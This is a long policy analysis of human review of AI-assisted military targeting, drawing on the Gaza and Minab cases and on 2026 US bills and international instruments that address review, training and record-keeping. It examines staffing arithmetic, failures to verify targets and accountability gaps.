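Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets a day and wants somebody to review every file first. If one reviewer spent 30 minutes on each file, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spent two hours on every file, the reviews would take 6,000 hours a day, or 500 people. Giving everyone one day off a week raises the staff needed to 49 and 583.

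| Review of 1,000 targets in one day | Hours | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 30 minutes each | 500 | 42 |
| Three reviewers, two hours each | 6,000 | 500 |
| Three reviewers for 200 targets, one reviewer for the other 800 | 1,600 | 133 |

The most thorough review in the table would take 500 people, which is a lot for one headquarters but only a quarter of the 2,000 who supported the 2003 cell. If software really lets 20 people do that cell's work, an army could staff this review and still need about three-quarters fewer people than in 2003. But the reviewers would need different skills from the 2003 staff, and lawyers and commanders take years to train.

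Commanders are the hardest staff to find, because the person who decides on the strike has to give the reasons for it. Spending two hours on each of 1,000 files a day would take 167 commanders, and even five minutes on each would take seven. An army can increase the number of people able to decide by letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes, but they will usually have less experience of weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

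The last row of the table looks like a sensible compromise, since few people would want three reviewers for a radar in the desert. But the army has to decide which 200 targets get the longer review. If it sorts them by forecast casualties, a school that the database wrongly lists as a naval building will get the short review. Sorting by the age of the intelligence and by what stands near the target would be safer.

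### Targets known in advance

Militaries distinguish deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the normal plan. The calculation above treats every target as though staff first heard of it on the day of the strike, which is far too pessimistic for deliberate targets.

If planners have 30 days before a campaign opens, they can spread the 6,000 hours for the three-person review over that time. That comes to 200 hours a day, which would take about 17 people, six of them commanders. Reviewing the 2,000 targets in the sworn declaration would take about 33 people, a number that an army planning a war weeks ahead can find.

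However, a review done three weeks before a strike may be out of date. Families may have moved into the building since, or a factory that was empty at night may have started a night shift. Somebody has to check again shortly before the strike, and cannot spread this work over a month.

Suppose the final check takes ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The checks would then take 167 hours of work, or 14 people on the day itself. If one check in ten finds a change in who is present, 100 files need a new three-person review, which takes another 600 hours, or 50 people. The army could avoid much of this by postponing those 100 targets. If commanders insist on striking all 1,000 that day, staff will be under pressure to find no changes.

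An army may also run short of recent information about the buildings before it runs short of reviewers, and adding lawyers to the headquarters won't fix that. Watching 200 occupied buildings for four hours each takes 800 hours of drone footage. If a drone can spend 20 hours a day over its targets, watching them all in one day takes 40 drones, which the army may also want for protecting its own troops.

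### Targets that appear suddenly

A rocket launcher that drives out of a tunnel may be gone in ten minutes. Staff can't write separate answers, swap them and call an aid agency in that time, but they can ask three short questions aloud: what the strike would achieve, who is near the launcher and how staff know this, and whether a smaller weapon or a short wait would do. If three people spend two minutes on this for each of 1,000 targets, that is 100 hours of work, enough for nine people. The delay to each strike and the lack of information are bigger obstacles than staff numbers.

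| Safeguard | Strike planned days ahead | Target that appears suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative review | Written answers, a second reviewer with separate sources, and a last check before launch | A few spoken questions, which the headquarters records |
| Training | Known failures of the system; past cases | The same, plus timed drills with planted errors |
| Override record | Reasons written at the time of the decision | Automatic log at once; reasons dictated before anyone knows the result |

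Training is the safeguard best suited to sudden targets because staff do it beforehand. An officer who has practised spotting outdated population counts might notice one in seconds. Override records also work for sudden targets, since software can store the recommendation and the time without slowing anyone down.

A target can appear suddenly without being urgent. If drone footage reveals a weapons store that will still be there tomorrow, its sudden discovery is no reason to bomb it immediately. Urgency depends on how long the opportunity to strike lasts, so an army could require staff to state this before they use the shorter review.

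Software can blur that distinction by making every target seem fleeting. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran Central Command until 2025, describing a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". By "dynamically" Kurilla may only have meant "quickly", but if he meant it in the doctrinal sense, the US built a system to handle a thousand late-appearing targets a day, without time for the month of preparation in the earlier sum.

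### Gaza: review time and permitted deaths

The best-known claim that people barely review AI recommendations concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army has used Gospel, a system that proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender, which searches databases for suspected militants. An April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that early in the war, staff spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was male. At that rate, one person could review 1,000 names in under six hours.

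The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It said its systems are tools that help analysts, who must examine each target independently. In a footnote citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues call the reports that targets were reviewed in seconds "likely incorrect" and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders accepted.

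These accounts may partly describe different things. Checking a name on a list is only one step in a strike, since somebody also has to find the person, choose a weapon and estimate who else will die. The army's statement concerns what its rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Practice could also have varied between units and months. The twenty-second figure is therefore weak evidence of how long Israeli staff spent on a whole strike, but the footnote's single source does not rule out that some of them approved names that quickly.

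The evidence that the army permitted high numbers of civilian deaths is stronger, because two separate investigations reported similar limits. The officers interviewed by +972 and Local Call said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after that day's Hamas attack, but said its forces had followed the law.

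A headquarters that raises its casualty threshold permits more deaths. It also saves time, because fewer files go to a superior, and can therefore clear more files without hiring anyone.

The forecasts seem to have been rough. According to +972 and Local Call, staff sometimes started with the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share they thought had fled the neighbourhood, so they might count five people in a house where ten had lived. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Human Rights Watch warning that Israeli digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates. A longer review would have caught such errors only if the reviewer checked who was in the house.

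### The school in Minab

A strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first morning of the war with Iran, at around 10:45 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The school shares a block with buildings that Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy uses, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target.

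An initial US inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the public account of what went wrong rests on press reports and letters from Congress. In July, 25 senators summarised the reporting in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In 2019, an analyst had noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a software tool that was not connected to the database planners used to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

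The military had a later chance to catch the mistake. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

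It is unclear whether AI contributed. O'Connor cites press reports that blame over-reliance on AI along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings, but Lyngaas says AI's role is not yet clear. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures. That seems reasonable, since the old database entry would have been dangerous without AI, but a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can act on many more old entries before anyone discovers that one is wrong.

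The US has made comparable mistakes before. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, lists a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and one in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified their target. In the 2021 case, US forces followed a car for about eight hours before destroying it. Having that much time did not prevent the mistake, because the people watching kept interpreting what they saw as confirmation that the driver was a threat.

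### What could have caught the error

The planners at Minab probably never weighed the pupils' lives against the value of the target. If they believed the school was part of a naval base, they would have expected few or no civilian deaths there. The failure came earlier, when staff should have verified what the building was. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

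Cullen (2026), in *Rules of engagement*, suggests that the targeting may instead have worked as intended, because the US was willing to accept a high risk of civilian deaths to hit an important target. The failure would then be in how the US weighed that risk against the target's importance. But Cullen also mentions the reports of outdated databases, and those reports and the analyst's unread note fit a failure of verification much better.

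Reviewers would therefore have approved the strike if the qualitative review had covered only why the expected harm was not excessive. Requiring them to find out who was in the building from a source outside the targeting database would have had a good chance of stopping it. The school had a public website with photographs of its pupils and was visible in satellite imagery. A reviewer could have searched for both in well under 30 minutes. Three reviewers with two hours each might still have missed the school if they all consulted the same database.

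Training would probably have added little at the last stage, since the commanders had reportedly received warnings that the intelligence was old. A drill might have taught them to stop when they saw such a warning, but the lesson would not have lasted if their superiors mainly cared about filling the target list.

An ordinary override record would also not have captured the decision, because a commander who approves a listed target is not overriding a recommendation. If officers had also been required to give written reasons for setting a warning aside, some might have reconsidered, as clinicians did in the antibiotic trial. However, if hundreds of targets carried the same warning, many officers would probably give the same brief reason, such as "urgent", each time.

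A more reliable safeguard would block any target with such a warning until somebody had checked the site against a recent source. If 500 of 1,000 targets carried warnings and each check took an hour, two people working 12-hour shifts could finish in three weeks. According to the senators' letter, the administration spent weeks planning the war. If so, it had time for these checks, unless there were far more than 500 old entries.

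Software could do some of this too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a flag might have alerted someone to the school, and so might a connection between the analyst's tool and the targeting database. But commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings and could have bypassed these too.

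### What commanders did with the time saved

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it leaves people more time to think, because the software does the searching and sorting. The arithmetic is plausible. A 20-person team striking 100 targets a day would have 2.4 hours of staff time for each target, enough for one person to review it carefully or several to review it quickly.

If the same team strikes 1,000 targets a day, the 2.4 hours fall to 14 minutes. Just Security's comparison suggests that the US used Maven in roughly this way, increasing the number of targets tenfold. Kurilla presented this increase as the system's achievement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who succeeded Kurilla at Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Smarter decisions could include ones that protect civilians better, but that is much harder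 to measure than the number of targets struck.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He also said that operators have exceedingly little time to review each file, but gave no figure. Lyngaas reports that the need for people to review and approve targets grew with the amount of data. The 20-person team may therefore not show that fewer staff are needed overall, because the work may have moved from finding targets to checking them.

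The public evidence does not show that the average review got shorter. Central Command may have added reviewers, and planners had years to examine many of the fixed targets in Iran. Still, the reported decision to bypass warnings counts against the claim that AI frees time for deliberation. It came at the start of a war that the US and Israel had chosen to begin and had planned for weeks, yet commanders still put speed ahead of checking.

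### Fewer people to study civilian harm

The Pentagon has staff who could supply some of the missing checks. Under its policy on civilian harm mitigation and response, they are supposed to help commanders understand where civilians are, reduce the risks to them, investigate incidents and apply the lessons to later operations. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations afterwards.

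These cuts affect all three safeguards. Civilian-harm specialists can give a reviewer a source outside the targeting database, the real cases that instructors need for drills, and the casualty counts that make override records useful. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past incidents often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks. Lewis considers checking the results more important than whether a human or a machine decides.

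The investigations need fewer people than the reviews before strikes. If the US investigated one in fifty of the 13,000 strikes, or 260, and each investigation took 100 hours, the total would be 26,000 hours, about a year's work for 13 people. Grave cases like Minab would take far longer, but even a few dozen investigators would be a small demand on a force with enough crews for 13,000 strikes.

Commanders also have to ask for the results, so staff numbers are not the only constraint. Cohen reports that by early July the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun the third and fullest stage of the usual damage assessment at Minab, because nobody had ordered it. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said both could have gone ahead. They also said Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which might have helped commanders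 who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

Buyers of AI can also leave civilian protection out from the start. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. Cullen, reviewing Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, writes that the project's creators mainly wanted to prevent soldiers' deaths and seem to have given little attention to reducing civilian casualties. A tool that checks every target against public maps might save reviewers more time than it takes up, but a buyer would have to order it.

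### The military cost of waiting

Slower decisions can get people killed. If staff spend ten minutes reviewing a strike on a rocket launcher, the launcher may fire at a town in the meantime. On the first day of an air campaign, every air-defence battery that survives because staff had not finished its file can shoot at the next wave of aircraft. Military theorists describe combat as a contest to observe, orient, decide and act, in which the faster side has an advantage. Lyngaas adds that the US faces potential adversaries that place much less emphasis on avoiding civilian casualties, so they may not slow down even if the US does.

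Delay can also lose a target for good. Gersten's complaint about the night Mullah Omar drove away is essentially that a legal argument outlasted the opportunity. A long review can even increase civilian harm, for instance if the enemy moves from an isolated farmhouse to a crowded apartment block while staff deliberate.

These drawbacks mostly affect strikes on sudden targets and those in the opening hours of a campaign. The White House total for Iran includes 1,450 industrial targets, and factories do not move. Giving each of these the three-person, two-hour review would take 8,700 person-hours, or about 19 people over the 38 days. Some factories may have been making missiles that Iran fired within the week, so delay would have carried some risk, but many strikes could presumably have waited a day or two while somebody checked who was inside.

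The advantage of speed also seems to have faded as the war went on. O'Connor writes that by July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The course of the war gives some reason to doubt how much the pace achieved, but it doesn't show that a slower campaign would have gone better. The US might have lost more aircrew in the first week and ended in the same stalemate.

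Slowing down only after something has gone badly wrong would limit the time and staff needed. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the AI system involved from comparable missions while independent reviewers examine the data and the approval process. After Minab, this rule could have removed Maven from similar strikes within days, while Iran was firing back. An enemy might also fabricate evidence to trigger a suspension. A narrower version could suspend only targets that rest on the same outdated database entries and leave the rest of the system running.

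The law allows for some of these pressures, since it requires only feasible precautions. A crew watching a launcher prepare to fire can take fewer precautions than planners whose target has stood in the same place for years. But if an army has enough staff to check 300 fixed targets in a day and strikes 1,000, it would have trouble arguing that checking the other 700 was not feasible, because it could have struck them later.

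## Laws and policies that would require the safeguards

The treaty duty to take feasible precautions is already binding, but it does not require commanders to write down their reasons, study how casualty forecasts go wrong or record the recommendations they refuse. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several laws that would require some of this, and governments discussed military AI and autonomous weapons at the UN. Much of the work in Congress and at the UN concerns weapons that choose their own targets, and it is often unclear whether the measures would also apply to software that advises a commander, like the system in the apartment block example.

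### What the main instruments require

Senators introduced six relevant bills in the first half of 2026. Chris Coons and Jack Reed sponsored the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026, Adam Schiff sponsored the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026, and Mark Kelly sponsored the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 would create a system for overseeing military AI, while Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would mainly prohibit particular uses. Kelly and Tom Cotton's Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the people who use it. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put parts of these bills into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law.

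| Instrument | Status | Review | Training | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Binding law for its parties | A proportionality judgement before each attack, in no set form | Instruction in the law of armed conflict | None for individual strikes |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Political commitment | Legal review of systems, not of strikes | Capabilities, limits and automation bias | Documentation that defence staff can audit |
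| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Proposal | Human judgement and control over the weapon | Measures against automation bias | None of overridden advice |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Policy | Senior officials review weapon designs | Capabilities and limits of the weapon | None of overridden advice |
| Coons–Reed bill | Proposal | Officials review systems before prototyping and fielding | Capabilities and limits | Test and monitoring data |
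| Schiff bill | Proposal | Operators analyse outputs under the law of armed conflict | Reviewed every quarter | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions, accountable commander |
| Kelly bill | Proposal | Operators can understand the system and intervene | Certification, and retraining after updates | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions, incidents |
| Gillibrand bill | Proposal | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Some understanding of the system | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses |
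| Slotkin bill | Proposal | Human judgement over autonomous lethal force | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Kelly–Cotton bill | Proposal | None | A study of AI's effects on skills | None |

The Protocol is the only binding law in the table, and it leaves the procedure almost entirely to each army. The Schiff and Kelly bills come closest to requiring override records, because a log of the system's output and the operator's action would show where the two differed. But neither bill requires a record of the operator's reasons.

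### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Under its training clause, people who use military AI or approve its use should understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The Declaration counts decision-support systems as military AI, so the clause would apply to a commander who reads a system's forecast of civilian deaths. But it sets no minimum hours of training and requires no test, so an army could claim to comply after a single lecture.

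NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and for AI that people can understand and trace, in any defence application. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, is more detailed. It also applies beyond weapons, and it makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. The weakness of both policies is that governments can revise them without asking a parliament.

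The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so this requirement covers AI used to screen job applicants but not AI used only for military targeting.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, which does not bind states, led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. For that meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made recommendations that focus on AI used to support decisions. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states can ensure, among other things, that people make deliberate and informed decisions, that systems are traceable, and that the speed and scale of operations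 stay within what their users can mentally handle.

Few other proposals deal with pace. Human Rights Watch adds a legal argument for doing so. It argues that if an army chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time to verify targets, the army cannot use that lack of time as an excuse. This argument seems right for fixed targets.

The moratorium is harder to assess because its scope depends on how the word "basis" is interpreted. It would clearly stop a headquarters from striking the block because a system had nominated it. If it also covered software that compares a target list with public maps, it would remove a check that might have identified the school in Minab. No major military power seems likely to accept the moratorium while a rival keeps using such systems.

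The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body initiated by the Dutch government, took a less restrictive approach. As its title suggests, the commission's 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, advises armed forces to build responsibility into systems from the design stage onwards. That could lead engineers to show the date of a population table on the same screen as the forecast, but a government would have to turn the advice into requirements.

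Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than AI-supported targeting, meeting in Geneva since 2014, but they have not produced a treaty. A UN expert group there has a draft text that includes a clause on reducing automation bias among the people who operate such weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. States also disagree about whether new rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

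### Weapons that choose and software that advises

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to the system in the apartment block example. The usual definition covers a weapon that, once somebody activates it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the example, the system nominates the block and recommends a bomb, but the commander decides whether to strike and an aircrew drops the bomb. The system therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if the commander approves thirty files without reading them.

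An army could therefore keep a targeting process outside the rules by adding an approval button. Civilians would face much the same risk as they would from a fully automated process.

A wider definition would also be a problem, because almost any software can influence a strike, even a program that forecasts the weather. Just Security describes a low-risk use in which an analyst sorts satellite images with AI and then verifies the results. It places AI-assisted target nomination, analysis of people's daily movements and strike recommendations somewhere between that use and an autonomous weapon in risk. Applying the same rules to all of these would require so many trivial reviews that the important ones would get too little attention.

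Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy, covers only autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, last updated in January 2023. Because the directive is policy rather than law, the Pentagon can loosen it without a vote in Congress.

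The House version of the defence act would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That wording fits the apartment block system well. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change". But the bill would leave the Pentagon to write the rules on responsibility, training and traceability.

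The Coons–Reed bill is ambiguous on the same point. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability", which seems broad enough to include software that forecasts casualties, but it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could read this as exempting all advisory software. Another could reply that the exemptions apply only to a list of autonomous weapon systems, and that advisory software was never on it. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to specify whether the bill covers advisory software.

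Schiff's bill applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as finding potential targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking them. The bill would clearly cover a targeting program built into a drone, but it might not cover a separate program on a headquarters computer.

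### Review, training and records in the Senate bills

None of the six bills requires a commander to state why expected civilian harm is not excessive. Where they mention review, the term mostly refers to officials approving a system before anyone uses it.

The Coons–Reed bill sorts systems into two levels of human judgement, but the levels reflect how much damage a failure could do rather than what a person must do about it. An AI capability belongs in the higher level if it uses legally protected personal data, or if its failure "to act as designed" would severely affect its mission. The software that forecast six deaths did not fail in this sense, because it worked as designed on an old population table. For AI capabilities, the only duty specific to the higher level is a privacy assessment.

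Another provision, which fits the problem better, would require officials to verify before fielding a system that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment and the data that could make the system fail. An army that took this seriously would notice that families had moved into the district and that the table no longer matched it.

Schiff's bill comes closer to requiring a review of individual strikes. Training, doctrine and interfaces would have to require operators to analyse a system's output in accordance with the law of armed conflict. The system would also have to require an independent review by a designated commander before any action likely to cause an "unintended engagement", a term that includes more collateral damage than the law allows. The review requirement is circular, because the review begins only after someone has judged that the harm would probably be excessive.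 A forecast of six deaths at the apartment block might never trigger a review.

The same bill would require real-time feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind an output. This may be its most useful provision for proportionality, since it would warn the commander before the decision if, for example, the count of residents was months old. The reported decision to bypass such warnings before the Minab strike shows that the law would also need to specify what must happen when a warning appears.

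Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. This helps when the software can detect the uncertainty. But a forecast based on an outdated table may look normal, in which case the system would report it with high confidence and not flag it for review.

A House bill deals more directly with that weakness. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs proposed a five-year requirement that commanders verify every AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI, except in missile defence. A call to the aid agency would satisfy this rule, but so might a check against the database that still listed the Minab school as a naval building. The law would do more good if it required a recent source independent of the targeting database, whether or not that source used AI.

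Kelly's bill has the most specific provisions on training. It calls for separate courses for operators, commanders and supervisors, certification in working with AI, and retraining whenever the software changes. Regular tests would check whether people can still identify targets and assess threats by hand, which addresses deskilling. But a multiple-choice exam could still count as certification. Just Security points out that the bills do not describe how training should deal with automation bias, and the experiments on failure drills suggest that this matters a great deal.

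The Kelly–Cotton bill would produce evidence by having the Pentagon assess where AI improves or degrades human performance, but it does not require commanders to do anything differently in the meantime.

Kelly's bill would also create a repository of incidents. Staff would have to report cases in which an AI capability selected targets inconsistent with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no strike followed. The repository would therefore document some refused strikes, which otherwise leave few records. It would miss others, because a commander may reject a strike on an apartment block as disproportionate without thinking that the system chose the wrong kind of target. The bill models the repository on aviation safety reporting and lets operators raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", which should make honest reports more likely.

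Slotkin's bill would affect advisory systems least. It would prohibit the use of AI for launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous lethal force without human involvement. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) bases the last of these prohibitions on human accountability in military command. The defence secretary could waive it in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people. That standard is sensible for identifying a tank, but nobody can calculate an error rate for proportionality judgements, such as whether six deaths are too many.

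No bill specifies how much time a person should have for each decision, how much information they need, or how independent they must be of the system's recommendation. An army could therefore comply with most of the provisions while giving an officer two minutes per file.

### The defence act for fiscal 2027

The standalone bills matter mainly because their language can enter the annual defence act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the act as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year. The previous year's act is already law and contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop AI policy, and many of the others speed up the adoption of AI.

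For fiscal 2027, the Senate committee took most of its language from Coons and Reed and added much of Kelly's bill. Its Section 1647 would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The committee's version would also train staff to question, override or disengage a system, create an incident repository, and ban the three uses in Slotkin's bill without a waiver. Section 1653 would require a clear and accountable human chain of command.

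Negotiators released a compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of the committee's June version and the version the House passed on 22 July. It becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The bill's title on research and testing includes a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, but none of that title's section headings concerns human judgement in targeting. Both chambers had placed their rules on human judgement in later titles.

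The act's effect on a targeting headquarters therefore depends on how the negotiators reconciled Section 1647 with the House's instruction to revise Directive 3000.09. The Senate committee's wording would put duties on records and training into statute, so a new defence secretary could not simply drop them. The House's wording would cover advisory software more explicitly but let the Pentagon decide how strict to be. The two would work well together, combining statutory duties with more explicit coverage of advisory software.

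Neither version would require a written proportionality judgement, so even if Congress adopted both in full, a commander could approve the strike on the apartment block with a click that the system logs.

### Checking a system before its first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. A program that forecasts deaths is hardly a weapon in the ordinary sense, but an army that rebuilds its targeting cycle around one has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, which it should then review. States have no settled practice on whether such programs need review.

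Such a review can examine whether the software shows the age of its data or hides alternatives from the commander, but it cannot establish that a particular strike will be proportionate. Its value also depends on test results, and Human Rights Watch argues that armies are deploying systems before they can test them reliably, which leaves their lawyers with too little to review.

Software also changes after its review. Under the Coons–Reed bill, an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant. If engineers replaced the population table with phone data, officials might treat the new version as already approved. The Schiff bill would require a new review when the algorithms, missions or operating environment differ materially. But it would exempt semi-autonomous weapons from advance review, although these are the weapons most likely to include advice for a human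 decision-maker.

Coons and Reed's proposal would let a Pentagon official temporarily waive the updated legal review for more than a year during a real conflict. Armies understandably want this flexibility, since a new tool may save lives in the first weeks of a war. But war also displaces people and makes old data unreliable. A waiver could instead require a short review within days and a full one within months.

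The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for much of the testing. Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With less money and new systems to test, the office would probably have to rely on the suppliers' own results.

### Inspectors and suppliers

Someone outside the headquarters has to see its records to learn whether commanders read the warnings on their screens, because testing before use will not reveal this. Kelly's bill would give the congressional defence committees a classified briefing at least twice a year on trends in the incident repository. Legislators could use these briefings to ask why a system keeps undercounting residents. However, officials choose what goes into a briefing, and trends would not show how a commander justified a particular strike.

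The Pentagon's inspector general could examine the strike files directly. The office's staff have security clearances and are independent of the commanders who ordered the strikes. But the law lets the defence secretary stop an investigation that needs access to sensitive operational plans, provided that Congress is notified. A stronger safeguard would entitle inspectors to a random sample of strike files, including those for strikes that were refused, so that they could request files without waiting for a scandal.

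An army could use its contracts to support inspection by requiring suppliers to keep every version of a model, give notice before an update and let government testers plant errors in sample files. These terms would be much easier to negotiate before a purchase than during a war.

Suppliers can also try to limit how an army uses their products. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove contract safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI.

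Even if Anthropic had won, those safeguards would not have covered the apartment block system, because a commander still approves each strike. US forces reportedly used Claude within Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose munitions. Limits set by suppliers are also poorly suited to protecting civilians, since a company can abandon them under commercial pressure and usually cannot see the strike files. The phrase "any lawful use" does not permit disproportionate attacks, but it lets the government alone decide what is lawful.

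### Holding a commander responsible

If these measures fail and many civilians die, criminal law offers some accountability, though less than people often assume. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". It would be hard to convict a commander who honestly but carelessly believed a forecast of six deaths, even if fifteen or forty people died.

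Command responsibility makes superiors liable when they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It therefore applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A general who let a headquarters work for months with old population tables might be badly at fault but escape this form of liability because every officer below had relied on the tables in good faith.

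In some of these cases, if records showed that the commander had disregarded a displayed warning about the table, prosecutors would have evidence of what the commander knew. The military could also discipline officers for carelessness that falls short of a war crime, for instance by removing one who repeatedly ignored such warnings.

Schiff's bill would require an accountable commander to be named for "each engagement or class of engagements", and defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. In the apartment block case, this could be a general who never saw the file because the forecast was below the casualty threshold. One name could also cover hundreds of strikes. It would be more useful to record both the officer who decided on the strike and the general who set the conditions under which that officer worked.

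The Coons–Reed and Kelly bills place duties mainly on the defence secretary and set no penalty for an army that trains people badly or keeps poor records. Congress could withhold funding for a system until the Pentagon complied, as it does with other programmes, which would probably get more attention there than requiring another report.

### The objection about discretion

Officers can object that fixed procedures take away judgement the law deliberately leaves to them. What is feasible depends on the enemy, the weather and the danger to their own troops, which legislators cannot foresee. If a statute required ten minutes of deliberation before every strike, a commander might have to wait while a rocket crew finished loading. An officer who made a lawful decision in four minutes could be punished for breaking the procedure. The threat of punishment would lead some officers to hold back from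 justified strikes and others to wait out the ten minutes without thinking.

This is a good argument against setting a fixed time for every strike, and may explain why none of the bills does so. It is a weaker argument against requiring reasons, because someone who must explain why fifteen deaths are or are not too many can still decide either way. The US military already requires its staff to use a prescribed method to estimate collateral damage and to be certified in it, and does not treat this as an attack on commanders' authority.

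Decision-support systems reduce the commander's discretion when they discard options before the commander sees them. A rule requiring the system to show alternatives, such as jamming a transmitter, would leave more of the decision to the commander.

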